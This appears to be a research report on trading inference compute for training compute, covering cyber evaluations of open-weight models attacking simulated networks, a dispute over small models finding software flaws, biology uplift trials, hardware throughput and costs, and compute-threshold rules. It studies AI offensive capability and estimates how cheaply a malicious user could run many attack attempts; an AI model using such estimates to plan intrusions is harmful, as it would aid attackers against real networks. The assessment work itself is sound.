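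On average, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of the long attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. Up to the eleventh step, it needed about as many tokens as Opus 4.6, a stronger model. It then stalled, and its remaining tokens made little difference. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

About 71 full runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost as much as one with Opus. The extra runs could be a large advantage on a task that V4-Pro occasionally completes, but they don't help if every run stops at the same obstacle.

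Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, also found a wider gap in longer attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of reporting by WIRED, describes Vals's tests on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to go through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

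An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so the price of one OpenAI attempt would buy about 6 to 23 DeepSeek attempts. Vals's percentages don't show whether those attempts would achieve the objectives DeepSeek had missed or repeat the ones it had already achieved.

Epoch AI estimates a similar lag. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) compared models on an index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a shorter lag in general ability, averaging four months since January 2026.

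These estimates can't be combined into a trend, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models. The best closed models also improved suddenly in April 2026, with the release of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A jump like this can widen open models' lag even while they improve steadily.

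GLM-5.3 has since reproduced some of that jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it is strong at building complete attacks on its own, much as Mythos Preview was five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so their judgment isn't independent. But Epoch AI also found strong results. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in six cases at roughly $1,000 each.

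Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. His forecast assumes a lag of four to six months.

These comparisons measured how long developers took to train better open models. None tested whether the weaker model could catch up if given more tokens. A user limited to GLM-5.2 in June 2026 could have used a huge amount of inference compute on ExploitGym without solving 105 tasks, but had to wait only until late summer for GLM-5.3. For such a user, waiting for another developer to train a better model can raise capability more than running more inference can.

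### The dispute over small models and Claude Mythos

Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the security company AISLE claimed that small, cheap models could find many of the same software flaws. If so, someone with a weak model and a large enough budget might not need Mythos to search for flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes the tests behind this claim.

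AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight models the section of code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected it, including the small gpt-oss-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results on a second flaw were mixed. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the problem and proposed nearly the same correction as the software's developers, while Qwen3-32B classified the code as safe.

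Mythos had to find the flaws in large software projects, while the small models only had to examine the relevant code. Fort had already done the most expensive part of the search for them by selecting that code. A fair comparison would give every model the whole project and count the real flaws each found for the same money.

Reading more code would add little to the cost, since gpt-oss-20b could read 10 million tokens for about a dollar at $0.11 per million. False alarms are the larger problem. Fort later gave the models a corrected version of the code from the first test. Gpt-oss-120b recognised that it was safe, and Qwen3-32B did so to a limited extent. In every run, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported flaws that did not exist.

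If a model reports a flaw whether or not one is present, its reports don't help locate real flaws. In a project where one of 10,000 sections of code contains a serious flaw, such a model could produce 9,999 false alarms along with the one correct report. Someone would then have to check them all, and an imperfect check would again limit accuracy.

The small models sometimes did better. Fort also gave the models a piece of code that looked unsafe but wasn't. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 judged it correctly, while most versions of GPT-5.4 and several Claude models got it wrong. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the code as well as the size of the model.

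Fort replied that the false alarms supported his argument, because they showed that the software for testing and sorting a model's reports matters most. He compared cheap models to a thousand adequate detectives who can search everywhere, while a brilliant one has to guess where to look. This is the argument for repeated sampling applied to a large collection of code, and it depends on the same condition, that someone can tell with little effort which reports are true.

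For many software flaws, a working demonstration is such a check, but building one may need a stronger model. AISLE and Vidoc Security, which ran a similar test, both left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building demonstrations. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so its results provide little evidence about small models. It spent less than $30 per file scanned.

Z.ai's later figures suggest that finding flaws and building attacks are different skills. CNA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with Mythos 5's 78.0%. The UK and US governments' AI institutes found a similar gap in attack-building for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the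 leading American models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If that is right, Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested. But GPT-5.5 was also one of the strongest closed models of its time, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model could replace Mythos.

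### When a failed attempt has consequences

In most cyber tests, a failed attempt costs only money. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to an attack. A fault in the simulation also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

A defender can stop the attempts before one succeeds. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the defenders to shut the attacker out. If these chances stay the same, the attacker succeeds before being shut out with probability

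p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This has the same form as the ceiling for an imperfect check, with detection in place of a false pass. If d is 10%, an attacker whose attempts succeed 30% of the time has an 81% chance of getting in. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the chance is 9%, and a larger budget cannot raise it. Detection therefore favours better-trained models over weaker ones that rely on many attempts.

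*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests AI attackers against an AI defender on simulated networks. Without a defender, the attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases across several kinds of network. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a military network of 15 machines, it contained the attack after 48 minutes with no machines compromised. On a business network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

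The effect of a defender was therefore large but uneven, and the study doesn't show how it changes with the attacker's token budget. Failure also matters more to an attacker who wants to enter one particular network, and may have only one chance, than to one who is willing to attack any of a thousand organisations and can move on after being shut out.

### Why biology is different

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended written questions in biology in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. The models had also become better at helping people during laboratory work. However, someone still has to test whether a good written answer works.

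A computer can run a program in seconds, but a biological experiment may take days or weeks because living material needs time to grow. The experiment also needs equipment, supplies and someone to carry it out. Contamination or natural variation can make the result misleading, so a careful researcher repeats the experiment. When an experiment fails, it may be hard to tell whether the plan was wrong or the person made a mistake.

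This makes repeated attempts far less practical. Suppose a model's plan works one time in 100 and each test takes two weeks. Finding a plan that works by testing one at a time would take nearly four years on average. Testing many at once would save time but require more space, materials and skilled work.

A model could still use extra inference compute to choose which plans to test. If it rejected 90% of the bad plans and none of the good ones, about one in 11 of the remaining plans would work, and the average time would fall to about five months. But nobody can know how accurate that selection is without enough experimental results to compare it with. Lack of hands-on skill is a further obstacle, since a person can follow correct instructions badly.

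*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. The trial assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differed by one person. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people finish the sequence, but by a standard approximation, its results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The results also apply only to models from mid-2025.

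Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). That version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. This worst-case estimate covers one model in August 2025 and doesn't apply to open models released since.

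The trial compared people with and without AI help, and OpenAI changed the model's training. Neither study varied inference compute, so neither can show whether a weaker model given more of it would match a stronger one in biology. The nearest evidence comes from written science questions, where much more inference compute raised VibeThinker-3B's score only slightly.

Researchers could test this trade-off directly by giving some novices an older model with a large token budget, others a newer model with a small budget, and others no model, then comparing their laboratory results. In RAND's two cyber studies, AI help went from no significant benefit to a large one within about a year, which is a reason to repeat such trials as models improve. Progress in the laboratory may be slower, because an AI agent can test its own code immediately but has to wait for a person to carry out an experiment.

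## What modest hardware can supply in tokens, time and money

An exchange rate gives the number of extra tokens a weaker model needs. The time needed to generate them depends on the hardware and on whether the model writes one long chain of reasoning or many separate attempts. The same server can produce tokens about 90 times as fast when it works on many attempts at once.

### Why many chains run faster than one

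A language model's parameters sit in the memory of one or more accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that models use. To write a token, they read every active parameter from memory and perform about two operations with each. The H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers but read only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. In the time it takes to read one two-byte parameter, it could do about 600 operations. Generating a single chain takes only two operations per parameter, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

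Several chains can share each read. The chip loads a parameter once and uses it for the next token of every chain in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per step on one chip as

time per step = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of chains and C the chip's FLOP per second. The first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower one sets the pace. They are equal when b = pC/2B, which is about 300 chains on an H100. Below that number, another chain adds almost no time. Above it, more chains slow each other down and total output stops rising.

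Nvidia's H200 offers a test of this explanation. It has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, and it generates up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second with Llama 70B, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC.

Adding chips speeds up a single chain only to a point. Each chip can read part of the model, but the chips have to exchange results many times per token, and the delays grow as more chips are added. In Erdil's model, a token generated at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much as one generated at the lowest possible cost. Epoch AI adds that the speed of a standard model rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so chips with eight times the bandwidth would generate a chain only twice as fast.

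Speculative decoding is a software technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this triples generation speed when memory is the limit.

### A server with eight accelerators

The 91-billion-parameter model from the first section's worked example takes up 182 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits in the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s with 458 GB to spare. Together the GPUs can read 26.8 × 10^12 bytes per second, which limits one chain to about 147 tokens per second.

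In large batches, arithmetic speed sets the limit instead. At 30% of their peak speed, the eight chips perform 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Each token takes 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, so the server generates about 13,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a million attempts would take about nine days at 10,000 tokens each, or about 2.4 years at a million tokens each.

The next table converts exchange rates into time on this server. It assumes that a better-trained model needs 10,000 tokens for the task and that the weaker model can spread its extra tokens over many attempts. The rate of 1.2 is the corrected figure for GPQA, and the rate of 2 is Villalobos and Atkinson's summary figure for AlphaCode. Both are measured in tokens or attempts.

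| Training compute replaced | Tokens at a rate of 1.2 | Time | Tokens at a rate of 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 160,000 | 12 seconds | 1 million | 76 seconds |
| 2 OOM | 2.5 million | 3 minutes | 100 million | 2 hours |
| 3 OOM | 40 million | 50 minutes | 10 billion | 9 days |

For a single task, one server is enough even in the most demanding case. The amount of training compute that inference can replace is usually a tighter limit than the hardware, since the evidence for replacing three orders of magnitude comes only from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Generating the tokens as one chain takes much longer than generating them in parallel. At 147 tokens per second, 2.5 million tokens would take nearly five hours, even without the slowdown that comes as the chain grows.

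Measurements suggest that 30% is a reasonable assumption for short texts. IntuitionLabs quotes a result from the cloud provider CoreWeave, whose H200 servers generated 33,000 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, 40% more than its H100 servers, which therefore generated about 23,600. If each H100 server had eight chips, as is usual, the chips were running at about 41% of their 16-bit peak. At that level, the 91-billion-parameter model would generate about 18,000 tokens per second, and the nine-day job would take just over six days. But companies often use 8-bit numbers in such tests, which doubles the chips' peak speed, so the real efficiency may have been lower.

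### The cost of a long context

A model's key-value cache stores some values for every token the model has read or written, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The chip has to read a chain's entire cache to generate that chain's next token, and separate chains can share little of their caches.

Llama 3 70B stores about 330 KB per token at 16 bits. If the 91-billion-parameter model stored the same amount, the server's spare memory would hold about 280 chains that each grow to 10,000 tokens, averaging 5,000 along the way. The server takes 24 milliseconds to read everything in memory, and each chain gains one token per read. That gives 11,700 tokens per second, close to the earlier estimate of 13,000.

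That calculation assumes memory runs at full speed. Epoch AI compared a similar model of inference with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The best fit to those runs had arithmetic at 65% of peak speed but memory at only 30%. The memory figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend exchanging data. At 30% of peak memory speed, the server would write about 3,500 tokens per second, and the nine-day job would take 33 days.

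Very long chains change the estimate far more. At 330 KB per token, the cache for a million-token chain would reach 330 GB, so the server could run only one at a time. Even at full memory speed, a million such chains would take about 400 years instead of 2.4. Newer designs use much smaller caches, about 35 KB per token for Kimi K2.6, going by Epoch AI's figures. A program can also condense its earlier work, as the software in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests did. The 2.4-year estimate applies only if one or both of these methods keep the cache small.

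Agents, which work in many steps and use tools, also process the same text repeatedly. Artificial Analysis describes typical sessions in which the context grows past 100,000 tokens while each output is often only a few hundred. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each adding 500 tokens. If the server reprocessed the whole context at every step, it would read about 10 million tokens. If it kept the cache, it would process only 100,000, but it would have to store up to 33 GB at the Llama rate while the agent waited for its tools. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, reports that long conversations can force servers to move cached values to slower memory or to disk.

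Processing new input is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, because it can process all the input tokens in parallel. A longer input has more tokens, and the arithmetic per token also grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, they could generate 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 input tokens, they could generate only 500 million, one-fortieth as many.

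How much a longer context delays the first token depends on the model's design. In tests listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the delay grew with the square of the context length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

### Models that use few parameters per token

Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. At the same 30% utilization, eight H100s could generate about 235,000 tokens per second with it, 18 times as many as with the 91-billion-parameter model, so the nine-day job would take twelve hours.

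Memory makes that hard to achieve. Different chains use different experts, so the chips must read nearly all 117 billion parameters at each step of a large batch. Even with 4-bit parameters, arithmetic would become the limit only at a batch of about 1,700 chains. A user making a million attempts has enough chains, but their caches must also fit in memory.

All of a model's experts also have to fit in memory, even if it uses only a few at a time. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which need 500 GB at 4 bits each. On a server with eight H100s, that leaves 140 GB, enough for about 800 chains averaging 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need about 800 GB, which is more than the server has.

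Measured speeds for these large models are far below the simple arithmetic limit. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with more memory than the H100. Each chip generated 255 tokens per second in total when each user received 75 per second, but only 117 when each user received 100. At the slower setting, eight chips would generate about 2,000 tokens per second for roughly 27 users, and a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 57 days. Larger batches could shorten that time but would slow each chain. The test also included 8,000 tokens of input for each 1,000 of output, which is more input than many sampling tasks need.

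The newer hardware is clearly better for someone who needs one fast chain. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, on one B200 server. At that speed, a million tokens take about 33 minutes.

Larger systems can produce cheaper tokens than a small server, however. Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems connect 72 chips, which can divide the experts among them and combine requests from many users. In SemiAnalysis's tests, these systems produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on the required speed, according to a summary on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. The advantage shrinks for very small, fast batches, which fit on eight chips. Forkast reported another test in which a 72-chip system supported about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

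FLOP per second is therefore a poor measure of how much inference a chip can supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents, by this measure, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Owning, renting or buying tokens

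Erdil assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, or $16 an hour for a server with eight. At 13,000 tokens per second, the 91-billion-parameter model would cost about $0.34 per million tokens. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens would cost about $3,400, and a million attempts of a million tokens about $340,000, again assuming short contexts. Because the attempts are independent, a user could rent 100 servers and finish the larger job in nine days at the same total cost. A single chain at 147 tokens per second would cost about $30 per million tokens, because it leaves most of the server's arithmetic capacity unused.

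Buying the server makes sense only for someone who will use it almost constantly. If it costs $250,000 to buy and $1.50 an hour to power and cool, it becomes cheaper than renting after about two years of continuous use. By then, newer chips may offer far more tokens for the same money.

Someone running only a few chains can usually save money by buying tokens from a provider, which combines requests from many customers into large batches. For two Llama 3 models, Erdil found that providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips charged $0.90 per million tokens for the 70B model, far less than $30.

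Newer and larger models cost more. Everpure, a data storage company, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Ten billion output tokens would cost about $35,000, ten times as much as from the smaller model on a rented server. V4 Pro could still be the better purchase if it needed less than a tenth as many attempts.

Prices for agents are harder to compare because most of their tokens are input. Epoch AI calculates that $300 pays for about 5 million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million with Kimi K2.6, which is $60 or $12 per million. These prices presumably include the cost of input. Cached input can be much cheaper. The AI Security Institute's runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 for 100 million tokens, about a cent per million, so nearly all of those tokens were probably cached input billed at a steep discount.

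Faster service also costs more. For GLM-5.3 running agent tasks on B200 chips, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* gives a hardware cost of $0.056 per million tokens at 98 tokens per second per user and $0.11 at 203, about twice the cost for twice the speed. These figures probably include tokens read as well as written, so they are not comparable with output prices.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

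Token prices for a given model usually change little from month to month, though Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Most of the saving comes from new models that match an older one at a lower price. Estimates of how quickly this happens differ greatly.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. Ruiloba Portilla gives the median as 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates a factor of 5 to 10. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, finds a fall of only about 40% a year.

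| Source | What it measures | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a set score | 50 times (median) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a set score | 5–10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks to a set standard | 13 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running Artificial Analysis's index at a set score | 73 times (median) |
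| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for quality, across all models | 1.7 times (40%) |

Part of the gap depends on whether a study measures the price of a token or of a whole task. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. *The Price of Progress* therefore counts the whole cost of running a benchmark. It also starts in April 2024, so it leaves out the steep falls of the first year, and it uses almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI did.

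A few unusual models can also distort the result. Ruiloba Portilla's median is 73 times a year, but a weighted average of the same data gives 32,000 times, mainly because o1 was extremely expensive to run. Excluding the score threshold that o1 affects most lowers the average to 27 times.

Zhu measured the price of models at every level of quality rather than the cheapest way to reach one level. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 10% to 59% a year, and prices did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. But the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models, each the cheapest for its level, behind the estimate of 13 times. The result is a reason for caution about the faster estimates, but Zhu doesn't claim that it disproves them.

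The estimates for whole tasks are the most relevant to someone who wants a fixed capability at the lowest cost. Most are between 5 and 13 times a year, well below Epoch AI's earlier median. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the earlier data is not ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and because developers may have trained models to do well on the benchmarks.

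That article responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that AI progress increasingly depends on longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use. Epoch AI agrees that a new capability can be expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate.

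Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. The fall could slow if models below a certain size can't do complex work. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the real saving may be smaller than the measured one.

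Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set limits on what a model may cost and asked whether the length of the tasks that models can do still grew. Even with the strictest limits, that length doubled about every three months. Redwood notes that models may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the models look more affordable than they are.

### Buying inference now or waiting for a better model

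If a task gets r times cheaper each year, waiting t years divides its cost by r^t. The table shows how much the $340,000 job would then cost.

| Annual fall in price | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $290,000 | $260,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 times | $200,000 | $150,000 | $68,000 |
| 10 times | $160,000 | $110,000 | $34,000 |

Someone limited to one server may care more about finishing early. If a job would take W years today, waiting t years and then running it takes t + W/r^t years. Waiting brings the finish forward only if W is greater than 1/ln r, which is about five months when r is 10. The nine-day job therefore finishes soonest if it starts immediately. The 2.4-year job finishes soonest if it starts after about nine months and runs for five, which takes 14 months instead of 29. This assumes that all the improvement comes from better models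 that fit on the same server, but part of the fall in prices comes from newer chips, which help people who rent but not someone who already owns an H100 server.

A user who decides to wait has to wait until a model appears that their hardware can run. The four-month lag behind closed models applies to the best open-weight models, which may be too large. For models that run on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the lag at a year or less.

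The exchange rate allows a rough comparison between waiting and using more tokens. MIRI estimates, on the fast side, that the training compute needed for a given performance falls by 1.76 OOM a year, or about 0.6 OOM in four months. At an exchange rate of 1.2 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute, waiting four months is worth about as much as using five times as many tokens. A hundredfold increase in tokens is worth about eleven months of waiting.

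For a task that normally takes 10,000 tokens, a hundredfold increase means a million tokens. The 91-billion-parameter model can write that many on a rented server for about 34 cents. If more inference can substitute for more training over that range, paying for it is much the better choice for a single task. If the same task has to be done a million times, the extra tokens cost about $340,000, and waiting becomes more attractive. If the model has stalled, as GLM-5.2 did partway through the AI Security Institute's long simulated attack, more tokens may not help, however many are added, and the user needs a better model.

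## What the exchange means for rules based on training compute

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is easy to measure and detect, and that chip manufacturing is concentrated. How well these rules work depends partly on how far a model trained with less compute than the legal threshold can catch up by using more inference compute.

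### Thresholds in force and proposed

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for the developer | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus a revenue test | Transparency duties | Enacted in 2025 |
| MIRI's Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and oversight | Proposal |
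| MIRI's Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI's Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a full new law.

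Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). The training-compute threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

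MIRI's limits are lower because it wants to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Ruiloba Portilla describes the limits as part of a proposed international agreement, so they don't yet bind anyone. They would have required approval for training Llama-3.2-3B, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They would have banned training Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 38 times the ban's threshold.

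### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference weakens training-compute thresholds. The research group Forethought published his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, in October. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute.
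2. Developers and users can repeat this gain over several orders of magnitude (OOM).
3. A model below a threshold can therefore perform like one far above it.

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The Forethought version includes a rule of thumb for such estimates:

effective OOM = OOM of pretraining + 0.7 × OOM of inference

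For the example, this gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or roughly 10^27 FLOP. The result depends heavily on the multiplier. At the two ends of Ord's range, about 0.5 and 1, the same model would perform like one trained with 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

Ord's range for the value of ten times more inference corresponds to exchange rates of 1 to 2. The range comes from Jones's work on Hex and Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates, so it isn't independent evidence for them. The corrected GPQA figure of 1.2 also falls within it. Ord warns against relying too much on his formula, because the benefit of more inference varies by task. He expects it to be largest for tasks with checkable answers and for tasks that would take a person a long time.

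Repeating the gain is more doubtful. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to match one trained with 10^27, inference has to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought this possible only for tasks where a model can make many attempts and each attempt and check takes little compute. If inference can replace one order of magnitude, as they estimated for most language tasks, the model performs like one trained with 10^25 FLOP.

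Ord accepts that many techniques reach a plateau. In the Forethought version, he writes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute might not be able to use most of it. But he argues that developers are quickly finding ways to use more. He cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

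o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the gain from o1-mini to o3 reflects better training as well as more inference. In the chart that Ord uses, o1-mini and o1-preview score between about 8% and 13%, and two settings of o3 score 76% and 88%. Only the difference between the two o3 scores measures the effect of more inference on a single model.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus in his data slightly weaken Ord's example. But the data don't include repeated sampling, so they can't rule out an exchange of three orders of magnitude on tasks with a reliable check.

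A model below a training compute threshold can use more inference to perform like a model above it, but models above the threshold can use more inference too. In the October version, Ord acknowledges that the most capable models will probably still be those that rely on large amounts of compute. A threshold can therefore still identify the leading models. It's less useful for showing that models below it are safe, because a dangerous task doesn't become harder when the leading models improve.

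Pistillo and Villalobos also object, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), that extra inference makes every use more expensive, so developers may have little reason to avoid a threshold by training less and using more inference. Ord answers that someone could use 100,000 times as much inference on a few important tasks and the normal amount on everything else. That strategy suits a person planning misuse better than a company with millions of customers.

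Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the objection that the base model still limits what extra inference can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations of improved systems used models at or near the frontier. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and GovAI, reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as cheaper models improve, even if the leading models stay ahead.

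### Examples below the threshold

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model that falls below the EU threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A model below the threshold can therefore compete with the best models of its time, but the example doesn't show that inference replaced training, because both models use long reasoning and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

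Goemans and colleagues give two other examples. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as o3-mini at its high reasoning setting after researchers used a new technique for scaling inference. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3 on several benchmarks using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although Goemans and colleagues consider Gemini 3 the better model overall. These results show that inference can narrow the gap between models on particular tests, but we can't tell how much training compute it replaced without figures for the closed models.

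Ord became more cautious between his two versions. In February, he wrote that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance through training-compute thresholds, but in October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. He also changed a heading about "breaking" this strategy to one about complicating it, and added that regulators need not abandon thresholds.

### When a need for heavy inference reduces risk

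If the best performance requires a lot of inference, having a model's weights is less useful to someone with little hardware. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the compute used to produce each answer. Open-weight models that need a lot of inference are also less useful, and less dangerous, than equally capable models that need little.

Heavy inference also limits how many copies can run at once. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only tens of thousands. The first systems that match human workers might cost more than those workers. That could give researchers and governments time to study them before companies use them widely.

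This protection is weaker against someone who has only a few tasks. The server with eight H100s in the previous section could generate about 13,000 tokens per second, enough for about 112,000 tasks a day at 10,000 tokens each. If each task took 100 times as many tokens, spread over separate attempts, the server could still complete about 1,100 a day. That might be far too few for a business but more than enough for someone who wants to break into one network.

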